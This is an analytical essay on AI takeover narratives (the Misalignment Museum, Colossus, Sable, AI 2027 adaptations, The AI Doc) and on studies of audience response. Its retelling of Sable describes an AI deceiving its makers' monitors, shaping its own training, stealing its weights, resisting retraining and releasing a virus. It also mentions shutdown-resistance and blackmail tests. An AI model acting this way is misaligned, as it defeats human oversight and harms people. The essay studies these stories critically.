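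The museum is set in a world where AI has already killed most people. The AI seized most of the globe to get more computing power, then realised that it had done wrong and built the museum as a memorial. As visitors come in, a monitor displays an apology that includes a description of them. ScienceAlert recorded one as "Sorry for killing most of humanity person with smile cap and mustache".

The best-known exhibit at the Misalignment Museum, *Paperclip Embrace*, is a sculpture of two people hugging, made from about 15,000 paper clips. It refers to a thought experiment about an AI told only to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI kills everyone, partly because people might switch it off and partly because it could turn their atoms into paper clips. In other exhibits, a piano plays music based on the activity of a bacteria colony, and Roomba vacuum cleaners roam with brooms. Spam cans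 with mechanical hands type out text from a model trained on *Brave New World*, according to Niche Museums' *Misalignment Museum*. At an altar called the Church of GPT, visitors can kneel and talk to a chatbot that answers in the "voice of God".

These exhibits are funny and a little sinister, but they don't explain how an AI would take over. The organisers had worked out an explanation in a 19-step storyboard in 2022. It begins with the apology, then covers the people who gave early warnings, the companies that ignored them and the politicians who acted too slowly. An AI goes through an intelligence explosion and hacks its way to more computing power. People respond by switching off computers that most of their infrastructure depends on, which hurts them badly. The AI survives in places that are hard to shut down. It takes more machines by force, kills those who oppose it, and finally decides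 that all humans are a threat.

The failed shutdown is the best part of the storyboard. It explains why people who can still switch the AI off might not want to keep it off, and it doesn't require the AI to have a brilliant plan. It is also hard to show in a gallery. Of the exhibits that Mission Local and Niche Museums describe, only the apology and the paper clips match any of the 19 steps.

The most serious objection is to step 17, in which the AI becomes so intelligent that it sees killing humans was unethical, since they no longer threatened it. It then improves the survivors' lives and opens the museum. One reader of the storyboard pointed out that this contradicts the claim that intelligence and final aims vary independently, which the paper-clip story depends on. An AI whose only aim is to make paper clips wouldn't start to care about people just because it had become better at pursuing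 that aim. Another reader doubted that the claim holds in practice but agreed that step 17 seemed far-fetched.

On a more generous reading, the AI might have cared about people slightly all along, but less than about its own safety, so it could be kind without risk once it had won. That would be compatible with the theory, because the AI's situation would have changed without any change in its values. But the storyboard credits the change to greater intelligence. Mission Local's explanation of the museum's name makes the same mistake, describing a misaligned AI as one with an "underdeveloped knowledge and acceptance of ethics". A misaligned superintelligence could know more about ethics than any philosopher and still have other aims. If intelligence did bring repentance, the safest thing to do with a dangerous AI would be to make it more intelligent as fast as possible. The museum probably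 doesn't want visitors to draw that conclusion, since it warns against reckless development.

The AI probably repents because the exhibition is a memorial, which needs someone to build it and someone to visit it. An AI that killed everyone and felt no remorse would have no reason to build one, and nobody would be left to visit. The apology also gives visitors a joke at the entrance and some hope at the end.

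Kim wanted to give people something tangible to look at so that they would understand the subject better, and she didn't present the story as a forecast. She told Mission Local that she wasn't sure such a chain of events could happen. She laughed at the idea of an AI taking her atoms for paper clips, but thought many other destructive outcomes were possible. One visitor with a master's degree in computer engineering said it was reasonable to worry about AI but hard to do so "because it's very far away".

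The museum's first show closed in May 2023. A second, free run followed from September to November at Thrive City, beside the city's basketball arena, as announced in Funcheap's *SF's AI-Themed "Misalignment Museum" Opening at Thrive City*. The arena's website, Chase Center, later listed the museum as temporarily closed and due to reopen in 2025.

### Exhibitions without a takeover

"Adventures in AI", an exhibition that ran until September 2025 at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, had no plot. According to Axios' *Museum exhibit on AI prompts hard questions*, visitors learned how language models work, tried Claude and ChatGPT, and could type in a question to see how much clean water it took to answer. They could also open filing cabinets of empty folders labelled with information that AI models lack, such as a national registry of data brokers.

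Each of these exhibits concerns something that exists now, so a curator can show the thing itself. The Exploratorium, for example, could measure water. No superintelligence exists to put on display, so the Misalignment Museum had to invent a future and find objects to represent it.

Anthropic, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI, was the main sponsor of the Exploratorium's exhibition about more ordinary ones. Exploratorium officials said the company had no influence on the content. The focus on ordinary risks may simply reflect the curators' wish for a show that a child could follow, and Axios found plenty in it that was unflattering to the industry.

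At the end, the museum asked visitors to write down their hopes and fears. Children and adults wrote about job losses and "machines gone wild". The exhibition had given them little reason to fear wild machines, so that fear probably came from films and the news. Eric Dimond, who directs exhibits at the Exploratorium, praised the Misalignment Museum's use of art but wanted his own show to raise questions without dictating them.

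TEO is advertising a touring exhibition for 2026 to 2029, *AI and Humanity*, whose title includes the question of who is in control. Museums download and print the panels, then hang them in a space of under 200 square metres. The panels cover algorithms that shape people's decisions, relationships and work, and close with the question of whether "AI is quietly guiding us". This story is much closer to gradual disempowerment than to a takeover, and it suits printed panels because it has no single agent or event to show. The producer's promise that visitors will leave "not only informed but challenged" is a sales claim. The panels can raise the question of who steers our choices without explaining how anyone would find out.

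### Colossus and Sable

In fiction, a writer can show the takeover itself. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and the story of Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared 55 years apart. In both, a new machine outwits its makers and ends up in charge, but the two stories differ at almost every step before that. The details of Sable's story here come from SuperSummary's guide to the book.

| | Colossus | Sable |
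|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Charles Forbin, for the American government | Galvanic, a private company |
| Its task | To command nuclear missiles and prevent war | To solve mathematical problems, then to work for customers |
| What it wants | Peace, under its own absolute rule | Strange things that nobody intended |
| Where its power comes from | Its makers hand it over on the first day | Theft, fraud, persuasion and a virus |
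| What people know | Everything, because it tells them | They blame a human for the virus and ask Sable for the cure |
| Who resists | Forbin and his colleagues | Nobody in particular |
| How it ends | People live as subjects | People die out |

Colossus, a computer the government built to prevent war, takes its job too literally and decides that the surest way to do it is to rule everyone. It offers the world a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied dead". This is a recognisable alignment problem, in which designers get what they asked for in a form they hate. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* calls the machine "emotionless, arrogant", in contrast to the neurotic HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The arrogance is there for the audience, because the film would have no villain without the computer's speeches, which gain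 little for a machine that already commands the missiles.

Sable's aims come from its training, which included games and exercises in deception and rewarded it for seeking knowledge and using resources efficiently. One night Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on hard mathematics. Sable spends most of that time learning and improving its own thinking. After an hour it is thinking in ways that Galvanic's monitors can't recognise. It knows the company will train it further on whatever thoughts led to good answers, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving a few modest problems. In the morning the engineers are pleased with the results and train those thoughts into every future copy.

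Galvanic then sells Sable to other companies. Copies running on their networks steal the model's weights and set up a hidden copy on 2,000 chips. Sable would like to make itself more intelligent, but it has its own alignment problem because further training might change what it wants. Instead it secretly replaces the weights of Galvanic's next public model, Sable-mini, and gains access to millions of people. For months it earns money as a remote freelancer, befriends lonely people and sabotages rival AI projects.

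Sable can't reach some military laboratories, though, and it still needs human workers to run the power stations. So it designs a virus that lets it decide whom to save. The infection feels like a cold, but about a month later it causes up to twelve kinds of cancer, and existing drugs treat only eight of them. Soon every AI chip in the world is running Sable-mini to design personal cures. A tenth of the population dies, the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and factories begin to turn out robots. Three years after the first night, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself safely. It becomes superintelligent, and its power stations eventually boil the oceans.

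People also fail in different ways. In *Colossus* they make one enormous mistake, building a machine that nobody can switch off, but then behave bravely and quite sensibly. Forbin pretends to have an affair with a colleague so that Colossus will give them enough privacy to pass messages. The two governments start replacing the detonators in their missiles with fakes. Programmers try to overload the machine and fail, and Colossus has them shot. It has also been watching the detonators being replaced, and it sets off two missiles as punishment.

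In Sable's story, many people make small mistakes that together let the virus out. A security guard is distracted, neighbours play the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult, and a researcher thinks stress is making him feel ill. This is closer to how industrial accidents tend to happen, but it leaves the story without a hero, and Sable is the only character with a plan for long stretches.

### Which parts are there for the story

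Yudkowsky and Soares explain many of their choices in the book's online supplement, which makes Sable unusually easy to analyze. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that the true future will be full of messy details that would seem weird and confuse readers, so the story they chose is "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Few scenario writers admit this so openly, and it fits Tversky and Kahneman's findings on coherent stories.

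The Sable story also slows the takeover down. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the first night to superintelligence. It describes this as possible in reality but too quick to be believable on the page. The months of freelancing and fraud, which supply most of the story's events, are there partly to make it believable.

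The single AI villain is partly a forecast and partly a storytelling choice. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* gives a best guess that one AI will cross some important threshold ahead of the others, as humans did ahead of chimpanzees. It adds that a story about rival AIs would be harder to write and full of distracting politics. The underlying argument does not require a lone AI. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from the group behind *AI 2027*, has several, and stories of gradual loss of control have no villain.

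Fiction usually includes safeguards so that they can fail. Isaac Asimov gave his robots laws that forbid them to harm people, and his plots are about how the laws go wrong. Dihal, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, calls the laws "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them. Galvanic's precautions serve the plot too. Kraus complained that the company does no real safety testing, but the book gives it half a dozen methods to stop its AIs from escaping, all of which had worked on earlier models. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that these precautions were included to challenge Sable, so that readers wouldn't attribute its success to cynicism about AI companies. They make the story more persuasive than it should be, because the same writers invented both the precautions and the AI that overcomes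 them.

Open revolt, on the other hand, is almost entirely a storytelling convention. Colossus announces its rule in a worldwide broadcast. The technical argument is that a misaligned AI would instead behave well until nobody could stop it. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis on its first night but chooses not to, because the proof would attract attention. A book can narrate that decision from the AI's point of view. Film directors have more difficulty, because an AI that hides its intentions looks exactly like one that is working properly, which is also a problem for people who monitor AI systems.

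Rescue is also a convention, and the argument leaves hardly any room for it. In the film, Forbin answers Colossus's prediction that people will come to love it with "Never!", although Jones's novel ends less certainly, with "Never?". In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say "the point of no return" comes when the company carries on despite the warning signs. The decisive scene is therefore a business decision near the beginning, and the exciting events come too late to change the outcome. Screenwriters usually want the exciting events to decide the outcome. *AI 2027* comes closest to combining the two, because its committee vote is both a business decision and a climax.

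The only part of their story that Yudkowsky and Soares present as a prediction is that everyone dies, which is also the hardest part for entertainment to use. According to *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), Universal held *Colossus* back because it was so grim, even though most of humanity is still alive at the end, and released it only after *2001* had succeeded.

### From page to video

Within months of the release of *AI 2027*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, published a film of it on its YouTube channel AI in Context in July 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), the film covers AI agents, job losses, AI that speeds up AI research, security crackdowns, misalignment and finally the choice between slowing down and racing. The BBC World Service also made a version. Its title, a question about whether this is how AI might destroy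 humanity, fits the race ending but leaves out the slowdown ending.

The AI in Context film took about nine weeks to make and cost roughly $160,000, including staff time. The team had planned something like an ordinary explainer but arrived at a cinematic style by accident, because the director came from film and the presenter, Aric Floyd, used to act. In its own review, 80,000 Hours attributed the film's success partly to its story and its "emotional weight at the end". The team also kept changing the title and thumbnail after release to see which versions people clicked on. Viewers watched 29% of the video on average, so many must have left before the two endings.

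Some viewers found the film too speculative, and others disliked its framing of America against China. Matt Reardon, in a critique of the film, objected mainly that it didn't make an argument. The same could be said of the scenario's main text, but a doubtful reader can open the timelines forecast or a footnote, while a viewer would have to leave the film to do that.

The team seem to have reached a similar conclusion. When they announced their third long film in March 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that they had been "circling around the central message" and wanted to go through a whole argument at least once. They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their 40-minute video retells Sable's story alongside the book's argument and interviews. Soares talked to Floyd for five hours. The other interviewees, who hold a range of views about the book, include Bill Foster, a member of Congress,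 and Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains what the video changed from the book and why. Some cuts were for simplicity, while other changes made Sable more like current AI systems, to suggest that a dangerous situation might not require a major breakthrough. In the book, Sable is one mind spread over 200,000 chips, and a person would need about 14,000 years to think what it thinks in a night. In the video, it is many separate copies. The book's Sable also reasons in long strings of numbers, whereas the video's reasons in words, as most current models do.

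In the video, Sable reasons in words that people can read. This makes the premise more familiar but removes much of the book's explanation for why Galvanic notices nothing, since monitors can read those words. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that readable reasoning would make their own story more hopeful too. The video's Sable has to deceive its makers in a language they understand. It could still do so, because written reasoning can be misleading, but this kind of deception is different and harder. The claim that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough depends on Sable succeeding at it.

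Shortening the story for film also removed some of the plot's logic. One viewer, commenting on the announcement, liked the film but couldn't see how Sable had stopped its competitors, or why the virus killed only 10% of people. In the book, the virus makes humanity dependent on Sable while leaving enough workers alive to run the machines. Without that explanation, Sable's careful strategy looks like arbitrary cruelty, and Sable becomes the film villain that Yudkowsky and Soares were trying to get away from, an AI that kills people for no clear purpose.

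The film's companion web page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists research on whether Sable's abilities are realistic, such as tests in which models resisted being shut down. It also links to several critiques of the book.

### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. The documentary has no fictional AI, so its drama comes from Roher himself. He is about to become a father, is frightened of AI, and sets out to learn what sort of world his child will live in.

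The film begins with people who expect disaster, among them Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo. Roher is terrified and looks for reasons to be hopeful, which he gets from optimists such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He also hears from critics of AI's present harms, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, and from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg declined to take part, and Elon Musk agreed but never turned up. The film closes with a call to action from Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and a code that viewers can scan.

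Nobody knows how AI will turn out, so the film ends with Roher finishing his search and settling on an attitude, the mixture of dread and hope in the title. But it opens with what one reviewer called a "Doom Parade", and a viewer who has heard that everyone may die will listen differently to whatever follows.

Many critics liked *The AI Doc*. The blogger thezvi, in *Movie Review*, called it brilliant and about as good as it could realistically have been. Siskind and Gormely (2026), in *The One Movie You Have to See*, recommended it to congressional staff and thought it covered the whole debate without oversimplifying. Book and Film Globe's *'The A.I. Doc' Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* gave it four stars out of five but found it a little cloying. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found more anxiety than technical rigour in it. Critics most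 often complained that Roher let his guests talk without challenging them.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, went much further in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. She accuses the film of false balance, which means presenting two views as equally good when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. She says it does this by putting Yudkowsky beside Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist, and by leaving out the most extreme things its guests have said elsewhere, such as Yudkowsky's view that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

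As she puts it, the charge would hold only if the evidence were overwhelmingly against any serious risk of extinction, but the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. That is a reason to include the worried side, though not to put it first or leave it unquestioned. She is more convincing about Harris, who appears as a moderate between the two camps. His organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for work on messaging among people concerned about extinction, and viewers should have known that.

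Weiss-Blatt's factual complaints are mostly fair. Roher asks whether anybody taught Anthropic's model to blackmail people, and Jeffrey Ladish, an AI risk researcher, answers that "it learned to do that on its own". Nobody told the model to do it, but the researchers had built the whole situation and closed off the gentler options, and cinema audiences didn't hear that. The journalist Karen Hao warns in the film that people near data centres could run out of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt replies that data centres used about 905 million gallons in one dry Arizona county last year, while golf courses there used 29 billion. Hao is a critic of the AI industry and isn't there to predict a takeover, so Roher seems to have been just as gentle with the industry's critics.

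Roher describes the project differently in Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*. He says that he and some equally anxious colleagues wanted to demystify the subject, and he compares the film to a "first date" with AI. That explains why he asks simple questions and lets people make their case. It is a weaker excuse for leaving mistakes uncorrected, because many viewers won't explore the subject any further. A caption explaining how Anthropic had set up the blackmail test would have taken a few seconds and left his own story intact.

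## What these stories do to the people who read or watch them

People who write or film these stories often hope to reach an audience that arguments haven't reached. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a post on an online forum, calls for a feature film, arguing that most people dismiss the danger as *Terminator*-style science fiction and that articles won't change their minds.

Psychologists have good evidence about how stories affect people in general. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how audiences respond to material about AI, and they have mostly tested headlines, articles and talks instead of stories. Their results also seem to conflict. Warnings about extinction can change people's answers within an hour, but people choose these warnings least often when asked which message about AI is most compelling.

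### Why absorbed readers argue back less

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". A transported reader's attention, mental images and feelings are all focused on the story's events. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with what the story implied, for example that such patients should have less freedom. When asked to circle anything that rang false, they also circled less. Readers who thought the story was fact found it no more persuasive than those who thought it was fiction.

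This has several plausible explanations. Objecting takes attention, and the reader's attention is already on the story. Stopping to object also spoils the enjoyment. Finally, a story seldom states its claims in a form that readers could dispute. If an essay says that governments would build robot factories for their AIs, a reader may ask why they would. *AI 2027* shows two frightened governments building them, and a reader who wants to know what happens next may not ask.

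Stories have a modest effect on average. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions, and behaviors* (2016), Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled experiments and found that reading or watching a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it, 0.19 with attitudes and 0.17 with intentions. The correlation with behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five studies. A correlation of 0.17 means that the average person who read or watched the story held the belief more strongly than about 63% of the people who didn't.

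That still doesn't show that a story persuades better than an argument. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found a correlation of only 0.063 between using a story and persuading the audience. The average person who got a story was more convinced than about 55% of those who got an ordinary message. Stories in audio or video had a detectable effect, but printed ones did not. If the same is true of stories about AI, the film of *AI 2027* may gain a little from being a story, and the text may gain almost nothing.

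Absorption is also hard to separate from agreement. Someone who already fears AI will probably become absorbed in the story of Sable more easily, so a link between absorption and belief could partly reflect what people believed before they read it.

### A film that 100 million people watched

The closest historical comparison is *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. About 100 million people watched Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City and saw survivors in the nearby town of Lawrence fall ill from radiation. President Reagan, who had seen it in advance, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

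William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans by telephone shortly before and after the broadcast of *The Day After* and found that opinions on nuclear policy barely changed (*Before and After The Day After*, 1986). In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues nevertheless count the film among those that drew attention to an issue and mobilised the public, citing a 1989 study by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak.

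Both could be right, because a film can make people readier to act on an opinion they already hold. Hardly anyone in 1983 needed persuading that a nuclear war would be terrible. But nobody could isolate the film's effect, because viewers had chosen to watch it and people who hadn't watched it still saw the news coverage. ABC also followed it with a live debate that included Carl Sagan and Henry Kissinger, so many viewers heard the arguments as well as the story.

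Trippenbach and colleagues think that AI stories face a harder task. In 1983, people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, but nobody has a memory of an AI takeover. This explanation is reasonable, though they don't test it. However, opinions about nuclear war were already settled, while many people have hardly thought about superintelligence, so a story about it may have more room to change their minds.

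An AI story could change people's beliefs (what they think is true or likely), concerns (what they worry about), priorities (which problems they put first) or actions (what they make the effort to do, such as writing to a politician). It could change any of these without changing the others, and the studies of AI warnings mostly measured different ones.

### What audiences come to believe

The largest experiments test effects on belief. Hoes and Gilardi ran three of them online in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, either about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its present harms such as bias, or about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read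 nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31, but this could have been due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

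This is good evidence that even a few headlines can change what people say they believe, at least for a few minutes. It isn't clear exactly which belief changed, because the question about capability asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone could think AI is capable of causing a problem without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

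A live event produced a larger change, though it was studied with much weaker controls. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening at Harvard in March 2026, when Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

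Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. Newcomers' estimates changed most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
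|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The figures for experts come from two people who lowered their estimates, too few to establish a trend. The pattern among everyone else is more convincing, and it makes sense that people who had already heard the arguments had less to learn from the event.

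The study had no control group, however, so nobody knows how much an hour with a different speaker would have changed the answers. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded. Of the 129 people who answered before the talk, 40 did not answer the second survey, and people who were unimpressed may have been more likely to leave without answering. The survey asked about earlier familiarity only at the end, when the talk could already have changed how much people thought they had known. Soares was also a co-author of the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure.

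The audience's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but an hour is a short time to become that much more confident about a question on which well-informed people disagree widely.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly to test whether describing AI as thinking and deciding affects readers' perceptions of it. They randomly gave Americans with no computer science background one of five packets, each seven or eight pages long. Four were neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, with or without humanlike wording. The fifth contained warnings taken from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a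 *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of the blackmail tests. After the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 97 readers of the warnings remained.

Hou and colleagues found that after reading a packet of warnings, people agreed less that AI is good for society and had less confidence in safety testing. They measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the results are ten times as probable if the packet had an effect as if it had none. The factor was 147,324 for the view that AI is good for society and about 37 for confidence in safety testing. For loss of control, it was 0.68, which is inconclusive.

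The packet about catastrophic risks and blackmail appeared to change people's view of safety testing but not of loss of control, probably because the researchers changed the loss-of-control questions. Beforehand, they asked whether people agreed with mild statements, such as that people may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards, they used much stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell whichever packet people had read. The table compares the warnings with the four neutral packets on five-point scales.

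| Average change in | After the warnings | After the neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| View that AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |

Agreement about loss of control fell least among people who had read the warnings, so the warnings probably made them more inclined to expect a loss of control than they would otherwise have been. Hou and colleagues did not test this, because they compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. Confidence about safety testing fell among readers of the warnings but rose among readers of the neutral packets, so comparing the two groups makes the fall look larger.

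Humanlike wording made no clear difference to people's views. This is somewhat relevant to stories, which routinely give AI systems wishes and schemes, but replacing "the model processes" with "the model thinks" is a much smaller change than turning an AI into a character. After reading the warnings, people did use more humanlike language themselves when they described a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.671 is below their own threshold of 3 for even moderate evidence.

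### Whether they worry

People can raise their estimate of a danger without worrying more. Hoes and Gilardi asked about feelings towards AI in one of their experiments, but their article concentrates on how people rate AI's capabilities and the likelihood and impact of its risks. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release about the study, says that people fear for their jobs more than for their survival. The published ratings don't quite support that, because they don't measure fear.

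The workshops that GO-Science commissioned for its scenarios come closer to covering emotional reactions, and they are the only study here in which people responded to actual scenarios. A research company, Thinks, brought together 32 people in three places. Each attended two workshops, the first in person and the second online. Facilitators told them that the five scenarios were deliberately negative and then gave them summaries to discuss.

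People expressed fear most clearly in response to "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a scenario in which powerful systems are everywhere and nobody can test them fully. They talked about losing their autonomy and becoming inferior to AI. One said that it might "get smarter than you" and get past security, and that this wasn't a risk worth taking. "AI 'Wild West'", in which many groups misuse moderately capable systems, made people feel powerless. They liked "AI Disappoints" best, where the technology stalls, because, as one person put it, "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

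So few people can't represent Britain, and the report gives no measurements from before and after. Participants had also voiced more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario. The summary may have been more frightening than the scenario. GO-Science says in its main text that one system may have become impossible to evaluate for every use, but in its table of public reactions it says the system may be able to "bypass safety systems". If participants saw the second version, it could have prompted the remark about security.

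The workshops suggest that participants found AI's benefits harder to imagine, grasp or value than its risks, a difference that a questionnaire would have missed. GO-Science thinks its gloomy scenarios were partly responsible. A takeover story is likewise easier to imagine than a technical paper's account of how AI might improve drug discovery, whatever the true balance of risks and benefits.

Most people will have seen AI in films and on the news for years before they read a forecast about it. Researchers call the effect of such long exposure cultivation. The idea is that heavy viewers gradually come to see the world as the media portray it. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI that could match people across most kinds of work. It examines how exposure to news and entertainment is associated with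 people's estimates of how AI will develop, and also "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways", in the words of its subtitle.

An association can't show whether news mainly changes people's estimates and films mainly change their feelings, or the reverse, because it doesn't show whether the exposure or the attitude came first. People who are frightened of AI may seek out films about it, and enthusiasts may read more technology news. Pintér (2026) reviewed research on science fiction about AI and robots and concludes that the fiction gives people a shared frame of reference, but that its effect on the public isn't linear and depends heavily on context. A viewer who has seen *Colossus* might find an AI takeover easier to picture, or might dismiss a real warning because it sounds like the film.

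### What they put first

Some critics accept that extinction warnings make people afraid, and object to them for that reason. They argue that public attention is limited, so fear of a future superintelligence draws it away from biased decisions, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this argument, which is called the distraction hypothesis.

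The experiments showed no consistent sign that warnings about existential threats distract people from present harms. In the third experiment, people in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones. The second experiment came closest to supporting the critics. In it, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third experiment, which had more participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher. In the first, the warnings made AI seem more capable of causing present harms.

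This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a person who starts to take extinction seriously stops caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence about public debate as a whole, because survey respondents can give both problems a high rating, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. In the University of Zurich press release, Emma Hoes carefully said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

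The comparison between the two kinds of risk also has limits. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2045 would have been right to call it unlikely. People also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms. Few people can think that human extinction would matter only as much as misinformation, so they probably rated both as very serious and had no room on the scale to go higher.

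In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs came first and children second, while existential risk had the lowest score overall. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

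This method gives a clear ranking because nobody can call everything important, but the ranking is only relative. The message about extinction could be quite persuasive and still lose to one about children. It is also hard to tell how much depends on the particular wording when each theme has only three messages. For example, the average for mental health was lowered by one message in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. That message was the closest in the test to a story, and the researchers list detached storytelling among the less effective approaches. But one sentence can hardly transport anyone, so we can't infer much from this about novels or films.

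The researchers also had a stake in the question. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, one works for the agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, which produced its own set of AI scenarios. They share the concern about extinction, which makes it less likely that they wanted extinction to come last. But they were looking for a theme that campaigners could use to build support for regulation, and they present the results accordingly.

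They explain the low score by arguing that people become defensive when reminded of death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers unconnected with their own lives. They think the events of *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to the public because people underestimate exponential growth. Their message test can't show whether any of these explanations is right. Hou and colleagues' readers, at least, did not simply dismiss warnings of catastrophe, but they were paid to read closely, and most people are free to stop. The average viewer of the *AI 2027* film on YouTube watched less than a third of it.

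Distinguishing concern from priority resolves most of the conflict between these results. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about loss of control. In a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs, a similar share. But respondents to the same survey ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment.

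People can also agree that something is a priority without putting it first. In a 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. At the Harvard event, 93% agreed before the talk and 96% after it. Agreeing did not require anyone to give anything up. AI researchers, too, can take the risk of extinction seriously and still not name it as their greatest worry about AI.

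### What they do

The evidence is thinnest on whether people act. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but their respondents only picked the messages they found most compelling. Their focus groups suggest that this is a poor guide to whether people will act. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely saw it as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the message test may therefore produce less political action than its score implies.

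In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked people whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it. They don't discuss the results in their article, though those results would be more useful to campaigners than another rating of how capable AI seems.

Stories that make people more willing to act on a danger may not change what they do. Jessica Nolan found in 2010 that people who had just watched Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* knew more about climate change, were more concerned about it and were more willing to reduce their emissions. A month later, that willingness had not reliably turned into action.

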